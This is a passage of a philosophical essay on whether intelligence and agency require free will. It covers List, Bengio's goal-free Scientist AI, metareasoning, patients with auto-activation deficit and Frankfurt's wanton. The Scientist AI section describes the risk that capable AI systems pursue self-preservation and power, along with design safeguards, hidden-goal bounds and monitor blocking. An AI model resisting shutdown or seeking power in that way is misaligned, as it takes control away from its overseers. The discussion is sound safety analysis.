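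If being hard to explain were part of what free will is, discovering those mechanical rules would remove the system's free will without changing anything in the system. List's realism avoids this result because it treats explanatory success only as evidence of free will. The researchers would have discovered that their earlier judgment was wrong. But the same realism can also support the case that the chess computer makes choices. List says that higher-level phenomena do not disappear when people learn how they emerge, so our ability to understand the program does not show that the computer makes no choices. List needs the stronger claim that the program leaves nothing for choice to explain, and the role of the objective function makes this claim debatable.

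### Could an agent choose without experience?

List does not require consciousness for free will, but *Choice Paralysis* (MacBride, 2023), a master's thesis at Georgia State University, argues that an agent without experience might be unable to choose at all. The thesis concerns agents in general. Its main example comes from Jean-Paul Sartre, whose student had to decide whether to join the Free French forces in England and avenge his brother or stay at home and console his mother.

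MacBride first claims that facts available to an outside observer do not settle what a thought means. He borrows an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine, in which a linguist hears someone say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", "rabbit part" or "rabbit stage". MacBride then claims that an agent needs thoughts with definite meanings in order to choose. When Pierre thinks "I love my mother", his experience of caring for her gives the thought its meaning. Without any such experience, he could not tell which action fitted his beliefs and desires. MacBride calls this choice paralysis.

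MacBride acknowledges that his challenge, as it stands, works only if experience determines what thoughts mean. List could instead hold that causal connections between mental states and the world determine what thoughts mean. MacBride replies that such connections leave too many possible meanings, as with "gavagai".

List could also deny that choosing requires so much precision. A driver can reach Victoria even if nothing determines whether she is thinking of the station or of a stage in its existence, because the route is the same either way. Lack of experience also doesn't stop a chess computer from producing moves. MacBride could say that it produces them without choosing them, but then the "paralysis" would make no difference to what the machine does. The two would disagree about whether selecting an action without experience counts as a choice.

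### Responsibility and the origin of goals

Two researchers at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran raise a different objection in *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that List confuses functional autonomy with the free will that makes someone responsible. By functional autonomy they mean pursuing goals without real-time human intervention, as a self-driving car can. They fear that developers will use List's account to evade responsibility by claiming "the system decided, not us".

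The researchers propose a higher level, called strong free will, for agents that can revise their ultimate goals in light of their values. They think this requires consciousness and emotions such as guilt, pride and regret. Moral responsibility also requires sensitivity to norms and the ability to reflect on reasons. They place all current AI systems at the level of functional autonomy, so people remain responsible for what these systems do.

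List has a good answer on responsibility because he separates it from free will. He thinks great apes plausibly have free will, although non-human animals largely lack the moral understanding that responsibility requires. A developer could not escape blame merely by showing that a system had made a choice. List also calls free will an emergent phenomenon and argues that intentions really do cause actions, so the researchers are wrong to say that he rejects emergence and treats higher-level descriptions as convenient summaries.

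Their point about goals is harder to dismiss. They appeal to the philosopher Robert Kane, who holds that free agents must be the ultimate source of their own ends. A goal that a developer coded would not meet this condition. List considers this kind of demand unrealistic, because no human being controls everything that formed her preferences and character. But revising a goal requires much less than being its ultimate source. A woman whose parents raised her to run the family firm can decide to become a nurse instead, even though she did not create the values that led to this decision.

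None of List's three conditions requires an agent to be able to revise its goals in this way. In reply to the objection that AI systems act only when prompted, List imagines a military drone that monitors a coastline over a long period. It evaluates threats, including kinds that nobody defined in advance, and responds flexibly. If treating the drone as an agent that makes choices explained its behaviour clearly better than the alternatives, it would have free will in List's sense. It could guard the coast indefinitely, choosing how to respond to each ship, without being able to choose a different assignment.

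## Scientist AI, a design for intelligence without goals

List's coastal drone has a goal that it did not choose. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to build an AI system with no goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call this design Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. The system would explain what people have observed, estimate how likely an answer is to be true, and leave all action to others.

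Bengio and his co-authors want to build intelligence without goals because they think it would be safer. They argue that a very capable system with almost any goal has a reason to stay switched on and gain power, because both help it succeed. They treat agency as a matter of degree, with three components: intelligence, the range of actions open to a system, and goal-directedness. By their definition, a system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, other things being equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A program that learns to sort photographs by matching its training data has no such preference, but it acquires one if someone makes it give double weight to cats.

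### A world model and an inference machine

Scientist AI has two parts. A world model generates theories about what causes what, and an inference machine uses those theories to calculate the probability of an answer. Suppose a doctor asks whether a drug will help a patient. One theory of the disease, with a weight of 0.6, gives the drug a 90 per cent chance of helping. A rival theory, with a weight of 0.4, gives it 20 per cent. The system answers with the weighted average, 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. In symbols:

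P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(T | D) · P(Y | X, T), summed over all theories T

P(T | D) ∝ 2^(−L(T)) · P(D | T)

X is the question with its context, Y is a possible answer, D is the data and L(T) is the length of theory T in bits. A theory gains weight by fitting the data and loses half its weight with every extra bit, the same penalty Legg and Hutter apply to complicated environments. No computer could add up every possible theory, so a neural network would learn to approximate the sum. Averaging also protects against overconfidence, since a system that kept only the leading theory would have given the doctor a figure of 90 per cent.

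*AI and World Models* (2026) points out that Bengio has not explicitly defined how much of the world the model should cover, so it may include people's social and mental lives. To predict people, the system would have to represent their goals. That need not give it goals of its own, just as a historian can explain Napoleon's ambitions without sharing them.

### Why the designers expect no goals

Current language models can pick up goals in two ways, according to *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). They learn to imitate text by people who had goals, and further training then rewards them for answers that people like.

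To keep the system from imitating people, the design labels each statement in the training data as something a person wrote, rather than as a fact. Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth, which is false. The system would learn that he made the claim and would estimate separately whether it is true. It would treat a sentence that expresses a wish as evidence about its author and would have no reason to adopt the wish.

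The designers would train the system only on a fixed set of data, to avoid rewarding answers for their effects. Suppose it predicts that a patient will have a heart attack, and the patient takes up running in response. Training would never use that effect to score the prediction, so the system could not learn that alarming forecasts lead people to exercise. Bengio and his co-authors call this property consequence invariance. The system would also keep no memory from one question to the next, so it would have nowhere to store a long-term plan.

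Some forecasts still affect what they forecast. If a trusted system announces that a bank has a 90 per cent chance of failing, customers may withdraw their money and make the forecast accurate, while an announcement of 10 per cent might have been just as accurate. The designers would ask the system how likely failure would be if it announced each figure. If both figures would be accurate, something must still choose between them. In the 2026 paper, ordinary program code outside the predictor does this, using criteria that people have written and can inspect.

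A predictor could also acquire a harmful goal by accident during training. Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on how likely this is:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

They first group possible predictors by their training scores. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. For illustration, if R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the limit would be one in a million. They argue that R and C are both small because serious harm would take many coordinated false answers, which nothing in the training rewards, but they have not measured either. The result does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents that people build on top of the predictor.

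### What exists so far

LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio launched in 2025 to develop the design, planned to start with open-source models, as Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) reported. In the long term, it plans to train a system from scratch, because a model trained to imitate people may have absorbed their drives.

By late 2026, most of the published progress was theoretical. The 2026 paper sets requirements for labelling data but gives no finished algorithm for doing so. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the statement that accompanied the paper, still presents the experiments that would test its assumptions as proposals. That July, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA was donating computing power to train and evaluate core components at scale.

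In one experiment on LawZero's *Research* page, researchers disturbed the internal activity of existing Llama, Olmo and Qwen language models while they processed one sentence, then asked them which sentence it was. The models identified it easily, often with perfect accuracy. This is relevant to whether a model might notice that it is in training, but it does not test whether a Scientist AI would lack goals. Related methods have generated causal theories in narrow fields, but Bengio and colleagues accept that nobody has yet shown that these methods work at a much larger scale, so the case for a powerful system without goals still rests on argument.

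### Choosing what to compute next

Answering a hard question means repeatedly choosing what to compute next. Someone trying to prove a theorem, for example, has to decide which special case to try, which lemma might help and when to give up on an approach. Making these choices well seems to require a goal, so a system that thinks well about hard questions may need one after all.

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald analysed such choices in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991). They treat a computation as an action that pays off by improving a later decision:

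value of computation = expected result after computing − expected result of deciding now − cost of the time

Suppose an engineer asks a system whether a bridge will survive a flood. The system has one hour left, and its best answer so far is yes, with a 0.70 chance of being right. It could check X, how fast the river will wash away the ground under the piers, which would raise its expected accuracy to 0.80. Or it could check Y, the force of the wind on the deck, which would raise it to 0.72. Ignoring the time each check takes, checking X is worth 0.10 and checking Y is worth 0.02.

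Checking improves accuracy only when it changes the answer. Of 100 such bridges, 70 would survive, so always answering yes gives 70 right answers. Checking X raises an alarm about 20 bridges, of which 15 would collapse. If the system answers no for those 20, it loses 5 right answers and gains 15, for a total of 80. Checking Y raises an alarm about only 4 bridges, of which 3 would collapse, so the total rises to 72. If an hour's delay is as bad as losing 0.05 of accuracy, X is still worth checking, but Y is not.

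Scientist AI would make choices of this kind. In the 2026 version, a component called the Explainer proposes statements that bear on a question, such as the outline of a proof, and the predictor estimates whether they are true. *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, calls this component the generator and says that it "directs attention to relevant features of the world". The 2025 proposal would train the system to find short explanations that reduce its uncertainty. The training method makes it pick candidates in proportion to a score, so if X scored 0.10 and Y scored 0.02, it would pick X five times as often as Y. It would sometimes waste an hour on the wind, but it would still tend to make choices that lead to a better answer.

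Fornasiere and colleagues do not require the generator to be neutral, because a neutral estimator checks its output, just as an examiner can check a proof by a student she does not trust. This works well against false statements, but omissions are harder to catch. If the generator produced nothing about the riverbed, every statement about the wind could pass the check and the estimator could still give a poor answer about the bridge.

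### Is ranking X above Y agency?

Ranking alone is neither agency nor self-directed choice, since a spreadsheet can rank 0.10 above 0.02 without acting on the result. A system that spends its hour on X because X ranks higher does act on the ranking. It meets the definition of agency used here if its internal states represent what it knows and what would count as a better answer, and those states guide its next step, even though it acts only on its own computation. Its choice of X is still not self-directed, because the designers supplied the aim of accuracy and X is a means to that aim.

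Bengio can reply that this aim is not a goal in his sense, because it favours no outcome in the world. The system gets the same credit for being right whether the bridge stands or falls. That is why aiming for accuracy could be much safer than aiming to keep bridges up. But the difference holds only if the system aims only to give a good answer to the present question, based on the data it already has. Bengio and colleagues warn that a system built to maximise its long-term accuracy could benefit from making the world more predictable.

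A stricter definition of agency also favours Bengio. In the theoretical paper *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) requires an agent to have perception, intent, a way of weighing what matters, constraints and feedback. A system that lacks any of these is not an agent, however capable it is. By intent, Ferreira means what the system is committed to, and a procedure that spends an hour on the riverbed may have no commitments.

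The Explainer might not even represent its aim. Training could give it a habit of proposing useful statements, much as evolution gave *E. coli* a useful way of swimming without giving it an idea of sugar. This is plausible for short chains of thought but less so for long ones. Suppose a proof needs two lemmas, and either one alone leaves expected accuracy at 0.70, while both together raise it to 0.95. To simplify their estimates, Russell and Wefald often assume that the system will decide as soon as the next computation ends. On that assumption, proving either lemma alone has no value, so the system stops. To get the proof, it has to work on the first lemma in order to combine it with the second. It then has a subgoal and a plan, and its thinking becomes harder to describe without mentioning an aim.

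### From tool to agent

The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems which only advise people will lose out to systems which act. One reason is economic. A program that recommends share trades has to wait for someone to read its advice, while a program that places the trades itself does not. The other concerns intelligence. A system that can choose its own computations, training data and experiments will learn more from the same resources than one that takes whatever people give it. The value of computation is a small example, since a system that can choose X over Y gets more out of its hour.

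Bengio accepts much of the economic argument. In their 2025 proposal, he and his co-authors say that competition between companies and between countries favours more autonomous systems, and that only global coordination can resolve this. They hope that countries would find it easier to agree on limits if a safer system already offered many of the benefits. They also admit that a user could easily turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carrying out each answer and feeding back the results. They propose that a second copy of Scientist AI should block dangerous answers, but say that technical measures would need support from laws and treaties.

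LawZero answers Branwen's second point by moving the agency outside the predictor. Under its plan, separate code that people can audit would handle searches and tool use, while the predictor would only estimate what is true and what might cause harm. Bengio hopes to go further. In an interview recorded in April 2026 with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, he discussed newer research that he believes could turn the honest predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. In his introduction, Wiblin mentions critics' doubts that the approach would be so sound in practice, and the risk that it will arrive too late to matter. The 2026 theorem does not settle those doubts, because it covers only the predictor and not agents built around it.

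These replies are relevant to whether such a system would be safe, which is Bengio's main concern, but they do not show that a system without agency could compete. Branwen expected someone to turn such a tool into an agent, and LawZero will have done so itself if it succeeds in building an agent around its honest predictor.

### Floridi's opposite separation

Bengio's system would understand a great deal and do almost nothing, and the philosopher Luciano Floridi describes the opposite case. In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023), a paper about ChatGPT and similar models, he argues that AI can now act successfully without being intelligent at all. A warehouse robot, for example, brings the right shelf to the right packer all day without understanding what a customer is, partly because engineers have arranged the warehouse to suit it.

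The two can seem further apart than they are because they use "agent" and "intelligence" differently. In earlier work with Jeff Sanders, Floridi counted a system as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state without being prompted and can adapt how it behaves. A system can do all of this without representing a goal. His notion of intelligence requires more than success at tasks. By the definition used here, a language model that writes programs, translates contracts and proves theorems has a good deal of intelligence, even if Floridi is right that it lacks understanding.

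### Can inquiry continue without an agent?

The 2025 proposal includes a plan for research in which the AI takes no action. Scientist AI suggests the experiments that would best distinguish between competing theories. If two theories are equally likely, an experiment yields one bit of information when they predict opposite results with certainty, and none when they predict the same result. People carry out the experiment, add the result to the data and ask again. They can repeat this cycle for as long as they like, but the AI does not continue it on its own. Fornasiere and colleagues say that the system does not desire "new" understanding beyond what it can deduce from past data. If it were left alone with the instruction "make discoveries", it would give no answer, because nobody would have asked it a question.

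Suppose a laboratory replaces those people with a robot and a short program. The program queries the predictor for the most informative experiment, has the robot run it, adds the result to the data and repeats. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes AI research systems that work this way. The predictor is the same as before, but the whole system represents the world in its weighted theories and an aim in its score for information, and it acts on both. It is therefore an agent by the definition used here, even if none of its parts is an agent alone.

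Open-ended inquiry can therefore work without agency in the part that judges what is true. But an inquiry that chooses and carries out its own next step needs agency somewhere, in people, in code or in the component that directs attention. Agency is a much weaker requirement than free will. The program in the laboratory can continue indefinitely even though it never has to consider whether information is worth seeking and cannot choose to stop pursuing its score.

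However, the score doesn't measure whether something is worth discovering. Counting the pebbles on a beach could yield more bits of information than testing whether a drug works. Someone has to decide which theories are worth telling apart, and in Bengio's plan for research, people still make that decision.

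## Patients who reason well but start almost nothing unprompted

Scientist AI would produce nothing until someone asked it a question, and a rare kind of brain damage leaves some people in a similar state. They can answer questions and follow instructions, and many do well on tests of intellect, but they may sit for hours doing nothing unless someone prompts them. Neurologists call this auto-activation deficit. It usually follows damage to both sides of the basal ganglia, clusters of nerve cells deep in the brain that help people select and start actions. *Apathy and the functional anatomy of the prefrontal cortex-basal ganglia circuits* treats it as the most severe form of apathy.

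The Paris neurologist Dominique Laplane first described the condition in 1981, according to Scientific American's *Drowning Mr. M*. *Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia* (Laplane, Baulac and colleagues, 1984) reported three patients with brain damage from toxic causes. Their intellectual capacities were normal and their movements were normal or only mildly affected, but they did very little unless someone stimulated them. Scans showed damage on both sides of the brain, mainly in the globus pallidus, part of the basal ganglia.

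Trillet and colleagues later described a man who stood for 45 minutes with his hands on a lawnmower, unable to begin mowing. The block disappeared immediately when his son told him to move. Ali-Chérif and colleagues reported another patient, who spent half an hour on his bed with an unlit cigarette between his lips and explained that he was waiting for a light. *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* (2004) retells another of their cases, in which a 19-year-old woman's parents left her to rest on a bench in a Corsican village one morning and she was still there after sunset.

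The same article describes a 60-year-old university professor who used to start work as early as three in the morning. After small strokes damaged his basal ganglia, he would sit opposite his neurologist, motionless and silent, until the neurologist asked the first question, which he answered briefly and appropriately. When asked what he had been thinking about during the silence, he always said he had been thinking of nothing. He never seemed bored, anxious or depressed, and he did not change in more than seven years of follow-up. He could still do some of his teaching as a matter of routine, and he went to board meetings but never spoke first.

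### When a larger reward brings no more effort

An experiment from 2008 suggests that these patients have a narrower problem than no longer caring about anything. *Disconnecting force from money* compared thirteen patients with auto-activation deficit to thirteen unmedicated people with Parkinson's disease, which also affects the basal ganglia, by depleting the chemical messenger dopamine, and often comes with apathy. In one task, participants squeezed a handgrip as hard as the researchers told them to. In the other, they could win different sums of money depending on how hard they squeezed. The researchers also measured skin conductance, which changes when emotion makes a person sweat.

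The patients with auto-activation deficit followed the instructions as well as the Parkinson's group, and their skin reacted to the money in the same way. But unlike the Parkinson's group, they did not adjust their grip to the amount they could win. The researchers concluded that the damage disconnects action from the emotional evaluation of a reward. The skin response doesn't prove that the patients wanted the larger sum, since it shows only that the money had some emotional effect. But it makes it unlikely that they failed to notice the difference between the sums.

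*Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes a related case in more detail. KD was 41 and had a normal IQ. After strokes in the globus pallidus on both sides of his brain, he lost his job and did not get round to claiming unemployment benefit. He had been a keen music listener, but when he moved flat he never set up his music system because he "couldn't be bothered".

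In one test, KD watched a light turn from red to amber to green and then moved his eyes to a target. The faster he moved after green, the more he won, but moving before green cost him 10p. An eye movement takes about 200 milliseconds to start, so anyone who wanted the larger prizes had to gamble on when the light would turn green. Healthy volunteers responded early on 42 per cent of trials, while KD did so on only 8 per cent. An hour after a single dose of levodopa, which the body turns into dopamine, he responded early on 14 per cent of the first hundred trials and 43 per cent of the last. Over the following months, dopamine drugs also made him more motivated and more sociable. This is one man's response, but it suggests that he had been able to understand the gamble all along and had lacked the motivation to pursue the prizes.

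Some patients seem to need a prompt even to think. In *Can we still dream when the mind is blank?*, Leu-Semenescu, Uguccioni and colleagues (2013) studied thirteen patients. Six reported a complete absence of thoughts while awake, and one reported a partial absence. The researchers woke the patients during REM sleep, the stage in which people dream most vividly. Four of the thirteen, including two whose minds were blank by day, reported a dream or other mental content, compared with 92 per cent of healthy volunteers. Their dreams were short and contained nothing emotional or bizarre. The researchers think signals from the brainstem produce this simple imagery during sleep. If so, a prompt can come from inside the brain as well as from another person.

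### Do the patients really reason well?

In some patients the damage also harms thinking, which weakens the case for separating intellect from initiative. The professor had excellent memory and concentration but failed the Wisconsin card sorting test, in which a person has to discover a rule for sorting cards, such as by colour or shape, and is told only whether each card was right or wrong. He had not found the first rule after 50 attempts. He may have reasoned badly, or he may not have come up with guesses unprompted, and the test result doesn't show which. The difference matters for open-ended work because making discoveries requires coming up with guesses unprompted.

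Laplane, Levasseur and colleagues described eight patients with similar problems. Their intellect was preserved, but in some ways they behaved like people with damage to the frontal lobes, which are important for planning and self-control. Brain scans of seven of them showed reduced activity in the prefrontal cortex. *Disrupted Auto-Activation, Dysexecutive and Confabulating Syndrome* (De Witte, Engelborghs and colleagues, 2008) describes a stroke patient who had auto-activation deficit, a tendency to produce false memories, and poor executive functions, which are skills such as planning and switching between tasks.

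Better evidence that initiative and planning are separate comes from a patient who recovered one without the other. *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* (Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues, 2019) describes LD, a 26-year-old kitchen worker whose heart had stopped after a heroin overdose. When he came out of a coma, he neither spoke nor began any activity unless someone stimulated him, and he had serious problems with memory and planning. Levodopa did not help. Between 15 months and three years after the overdose, his scores for loss of drive and emotional indifference improved by about 75 per cent, and he began choosing films to watch and going shopping. His thinking hardly changed. Asked to recall a list of words after a delay, without help, he remembered 5 at the earlier test and 3 at the later one, compared with about 14 for a healthy person. He still relied on others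 to organise complicated tasks.

Riveros and colleagues also cite one patient who lost initiative but had no executive problems, and another who had executive problems but kept initiative. They suggest that the lower part of the basal ganglia supports motivation and the upper part supports cognition. They acknowledge that LD's brain damage was diffuse, which makes it harder to trace his symptoms to particular areas.

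This evidence comes from a small number of people, and damage to the basal ganglia does not reliably cause a loss of initiative. *The behavioural and motor consequences of focal lesions of the basal ganglia* reports abulia, a marked loss of initiative, in 28 per cent of people with damage to the caudate nucleus, but in only 10 per cent of those with damage to the lentiform nuclei, which include the globus pallidus. Even a few well-documented cases can show that good reasoning does not guarantee that a person will start anything, though they cannot show that every kind of reasoning survives a loss of initiative.

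### Nyholm's objection and List's reply

Neurologists have compared patients who need such constant prompting to robots. One objection to free will in machines is likewise that they act only when people prompt them. In a 2024 draft of his paper on free will in AI, List quotes a version of this objection from the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who argues that AI systems do not act "on their own, independently of any human beings". Nyholm thinks we should describe their agency as part of a collaboration between humans and robots, because people start, supervise and manage what these systems do.

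List accepts that many AI systems are reactive. A self-driving car does nothing until someone gives it a destination, and many language models produce text only when prompted. But he claims only that a system has free will while it is making choices. Between prompts, its agency may be dormant, like that of a hibernating animal. He also thinks initiative comes in degrees, depending on how complex, flexible and long-term a system's objectives are. A designer could build a robotic pet that acts spontaneously to keep its owner company, and some AI agents already set their own tasks.

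Hibernation is an imperfect comparison because the animal wakes up without being told to. The man at the lawnmower is closer to what List needs, since he did need someone to prompt him, and few people would deny that he mowed the lawn himself.

The lawnmower case also gives Nyholm a possible response. The man already had his hands on the mower, so he had apparently meant to cut the grass before his son spoke, and his son's words prompted him to act on that intention. A chatbot told to "plan a holiday in Portugal" had no such goal beforehand, so the instruction supplies the goal as well as the prompt to start. List could correctly reply that his account does not require an intention to exist during the dormant phase, but that means "dormant" describes the man better than the chatbot.

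### Does a prompted patient choose freely?

One patient with auto-activation deficit spent most of his time inactive, yet he could play bridge at a high level when someone prompted him. The prompt explains why he starts playing, but he decides what to bid and which card to lead. He therefore seems to meet List's three conditions for free will. He has a goal (agency) and several legal cards to choose from (alternatives), and his judgment about the hand determines which one he plays (causal control).

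An unprompted action isn't necessarily free either. Some of the patients do start certain things by themselves, but these tend to be the behaviours they have least choice about. One of Laplane's early patients felt an "absolute necessity" to count until reaching a multiple of nine. Nobody had asked for the counting, but List would not treat it as free, because he excludes compulsive actions. Whether someone else prompted an action is therefore a poor test of whether the agent chose it.

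It is less clear that the bridge player chose to play bridge. If he would have gone for a walk just as readily had his wife suggested one, then she was choosing how he spent the evening, and he was choosing only how to carry out her suggestion. Another patient in *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease*, a retired police officer, ate dishes he used to dislike with as much apparent satisfaction as his old favourites. If a patient's preferences have flattened in this way, he has little basis for choosing one suggestion over another.

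The grip-force experiment raises a similar problem for List's condition of causal control. When the researchers told a patient how hard to squeeze, his intention to comply controlled his grip. But when they left the effort up to him, the size of the prize did not affect his grip, even though his skin reacted to the money. If he did want the larger prize more, that desire did not control his grip. A patient may therefore choose freely when he carries out a definite instruction and much less freely when he has to decide for himself how much something is worth.

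This makes open-ended assignments especially hard for a patient with auto-activation deficit. He might contribute to a research project for months if someone suggested each step, but if left alone with the instruction "make discoveries", he would probably do nothing.

### Verschure's six capacities

The neuroscientist Paul Verschure's theory of free will helps to describe what such a patient has lost. In two 2026 papers in *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society B*, Verschure argues that free will is a product of evolution. He breaks it down into six capacities, which together he calls Responsible Autonomy, as NewsBreak's *Free will is not an illusion but a control achievement* reports. The Brighter Side of News' *Free will is not an illusion* illustrates them with a person who finds a wallet on the pavement when already late for work:

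- Active decoupling is the ability to think about what is not present, such as the owner discovering the loss.
- Endogenous drive means having needs and priorities of one's own, such as getting to work on time.
- Leeway means that several courses of action are genuinely available, such as taking the wallet to a shop or leaving it where it is.
- Normative self-governance brings a rule into the decision, such as respect for other people's property.
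- Diachronic integrity connects the choice to commitments that last over time.
- Experiential ownership is the sense of having started and controlled the action.

The same person can have more or less of each capacity at different times. Someone in a hurry, for example, may consider fewer options.

Endogenous drive is the clearest loss in auto-activation deficit. The retired police officer never asked for food, even after more than 24 hours without eating. Active decoupling and leeway seem to survive but need a prompt. The bridge player must be able to imagine his opponents' cards and compare ways of playing his own. A patient whose mind is blank isn't imagining or comparing anything, though he might list several options if asked.

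The professor seems to have kept his normative self-governance. He told his neurologist that he had to force himself to get up in the morning and did things "just because I ought to, without any liking or enthusiasm". He could therefore start some actions without being prompted, with a sense of duty partly replacing desire as his motive. This suggests that some such patients can still direct themselves to some extent. Diachronic integrity is harder to judge, because the professor kept some of his old commitments while KD gave up most of his.

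There is little sign that patients stop experiencing their inaction as their own. Scientific American reports that Mr. M, who suddenly stopped swimming and almost drowned, later told his family that he just hadn't wanted to swim any more. He described his inaction as his own, although losing the ability to want things may explain it better than a decision to stop.

Verschure proposes testing machines for the six capacities with the Evaluation Suite for Responsible Autonomy. Researchers would look for the mechanism behind a capacity, alter that mechanism and check whether the system's decisions changed as predicted. A system's own account of its choices would not be enough evidence. Most of these experiments have not been done, and a researcher who can use only a system's public interface may not be able to tell whether it has the capacities.

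In the grip-force experiment, researchers changed the reward and checked whether effort changed with it. A similar test would be useful for AI agents. A timer that prompts a chatbot every hour would remove the need for a person to start it, but would not give it any priorities. If an agent worked harder on a task when researchers raised the task's value, and less hard when they lowered it, its effort would depend on value in a way that the patients' effort appears not to. This could be true even if its designers had chosen everything it valued.

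## Frankfurt's wanton, who reasons but does not care which desire moves him

The patients with auto-activation deficit could often reason well, but little moved them to act. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt introduced the "wanton", who reasons well and acts readily on his desires but does not care which of them he acts on. Frankfurt argues there that the essence of being a person lies in the will, not in reason.

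### Wanting to want something

A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as eat or sleep. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some first-order desire. Frankfurt's example is a doctor who treats drug addicts and thinks he would help them better if he knew what their craving was like. He wants to want the drug but does not want to take it, and he might sensibly make sure that he couldn't take it if the craving came.

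The doctor wants to have a desire without acting on it. More often, people want a particular desire to move them to act. Frankfurt calls the desire that actually moves someone to act that person's "will", and he calls wanting a particular desire to be one's will a second-order volition. A man at his desk wants to work and also wants to check the football scores. If he wants the desire to work to be the one that moves him, he has a second-order volition, and what he does next will satisfy or frustrate it.

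A wanton has first-order desires but no second-order volitions. Frankfurt includes all non-human animals that have desires, all very young children and perhaps some adults. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare call this "a bit stipulative", since most of us would still call an adult without such volitions a person. On Frankfurt's account, a wanton can still deliberate, and one desire may hold another in check. He writes that "a wanton may possess and employ rational faculties of a high order". The wanton uses them to work out how to get what he wants, but never asks whether his desires are worth having.

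### Three addicts

Frankfurt illustrates the difference with drug addicts who have the same physical addiction and cannot resist it. The unwilling addict hates his craving and tries everything he can think of to overcome it. He wants both to take the drug and to abstain, but he identifies with the desire to abstain. For Frankfurt, the addict can therefore say that the force making him take the drug is not his own, even though the craving is literally his.

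The wanton addict may be just as torn, and he may think hard about where to find a dealer and how to pay. But he has no preference about which desire moves him to act, so although some desire of his goes unsatisfied whatever happens, he has not lost a struggle.

The willing addict is delighted with his addiction. If the craving began to fade, he would take steps to revive it.

The willing addict's case separates acting freely from having a free will. On Frankfurt's account, a person has a free will if he is free to have the will he wants, meaning he could have made a different desire his will. The willing addict's will is not free, because the craving would move him whether or not he approved of it. Yet he takes the drug freely, since the craving moves him partly because he wants it to. Frankfurt thinks he may be morally responsible for taking it, even if somebody else deliberately made him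 an addict. A person can also have a free will without being free to act on it. Someone who does not know that his door is locked can decide to leave as freely as ever, although he cannot do so.

The unwilling addict also lacks free will, because he does not want to be moved by the desire that moves him. The wanton lacks it "by default", as Frankfurt puts it, because he has no wishes about which desire moves him.

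Of the cases so far, the wanton is the clearest example of intelligence and agency without free will. He has no brain damage that might have harmed his reasoning, and nobody doubts that he has goals. The case is clear partly because Frankfurt invented it. It shows that the concepts of intelligence and agency don't require free will, but not that anyone could live like this for long. The conclusion that the wanton lacks free will also depends on Frankfurt's account of it. When a wanton who has no addiction orders fish rather than chicken, he seems to meet List's three conditions for free will, since he has a goal, two dishes he could order and a desire that makes the difference to what he orders. Even if List is right to call that free will, the wanton still has no view about which of his desires should move him.

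### Is a second-order desire just one more desire?

Four years later, Watson (1975) asked in *Free Agency* why second-order volitions should have any special authority. The man at his desk wants to work, wants to check the scores, and wants the desire to work to win. This second-order desire is still only a desire, so adding it "is just to increase the number of contenders". The man might not care whether it wins either, and he could then be a wanton about his second-order desires. Adding a third or fourth order would only raise the same question.

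Frankfurt had seen that the series of higher-order desires might go on forever. He argued that when a person commits himself decisively to a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question to ask. Watson thought this arbitrary, because it rules out further questions without explaining why the commitment is the person's own.

Watson's own account relies on the difference between desiring and valuing. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet, yet see nothing good in doing so, not even a slight good that isn't worth the trouble. A person's values are, for Watson, the principles and ends that person would put forward, in a cool and honest moment, as making up a good and defensible life. A free agent can turn those values into action.

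Watson also doubts that people usually begin by inspecting their desires. The man at his desk is more likely to ask whether the report is worth finishing tonight. If he decides it is, that judgment will make him want to be moved by his desire to work.

On Watson's view, the wanton's real problem is that he doesn't judge what is worth doing. Watson contrasts two ideas of what reason does, one from David Hume and one from Plato. For Hume, we use reason to calculate which action has the best expected result, given the value of each outcome. For Plato, we also use it to decide what the outcomes are worth. The wanton can reason very well in Hume's sense, as a chess computer does when it chooses moves using a scoring rule it did not write.

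Frankfurt returned to the problem in a later essay, *Identification and Wholeheartedness*. According to notes on his later work from MIT OpenCourseWare, he came to understand identifying with a desire in terms of decisions, and compared this to checking a sum. Someone adding up a column of figures could check the total forever, but it is not arbitrary to stop once he is satisfied that it is right. A person can likewise settle on a desire without reservation, or, in Frankfurt's term, wholeheartedly. This need not involve moral approval, since people can accept trivial desires as their own.

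This is a better answer than "resounds", but the comparison is limited. The total has a correct value, so confidence in it can be well founded. It is harder to say what would justify confidence about a desire, unless the person has values to check it against, and then Watson's account seems to provide the explanation. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, similarly concludes that Frankfurt's later accounts stop the endless series but do not give sufficient grounds for being a person. The reply also relies on decisions, and a decision need not be about a desire, since the man can simply decide to finish the report.

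### Three years on a canal

Suppose a wanton historian wants to write a history of a canal, which will take three years. He is a good researcher, and each month he works on whatever attracts him most. If there is a one in ten chance each month that another subject attracts him more, and he never returns to a subject he has left, his chance of finishing the history is 0.9^36, or about 2 per cent. He may reason carefully about each change of subject and still never finish a book.

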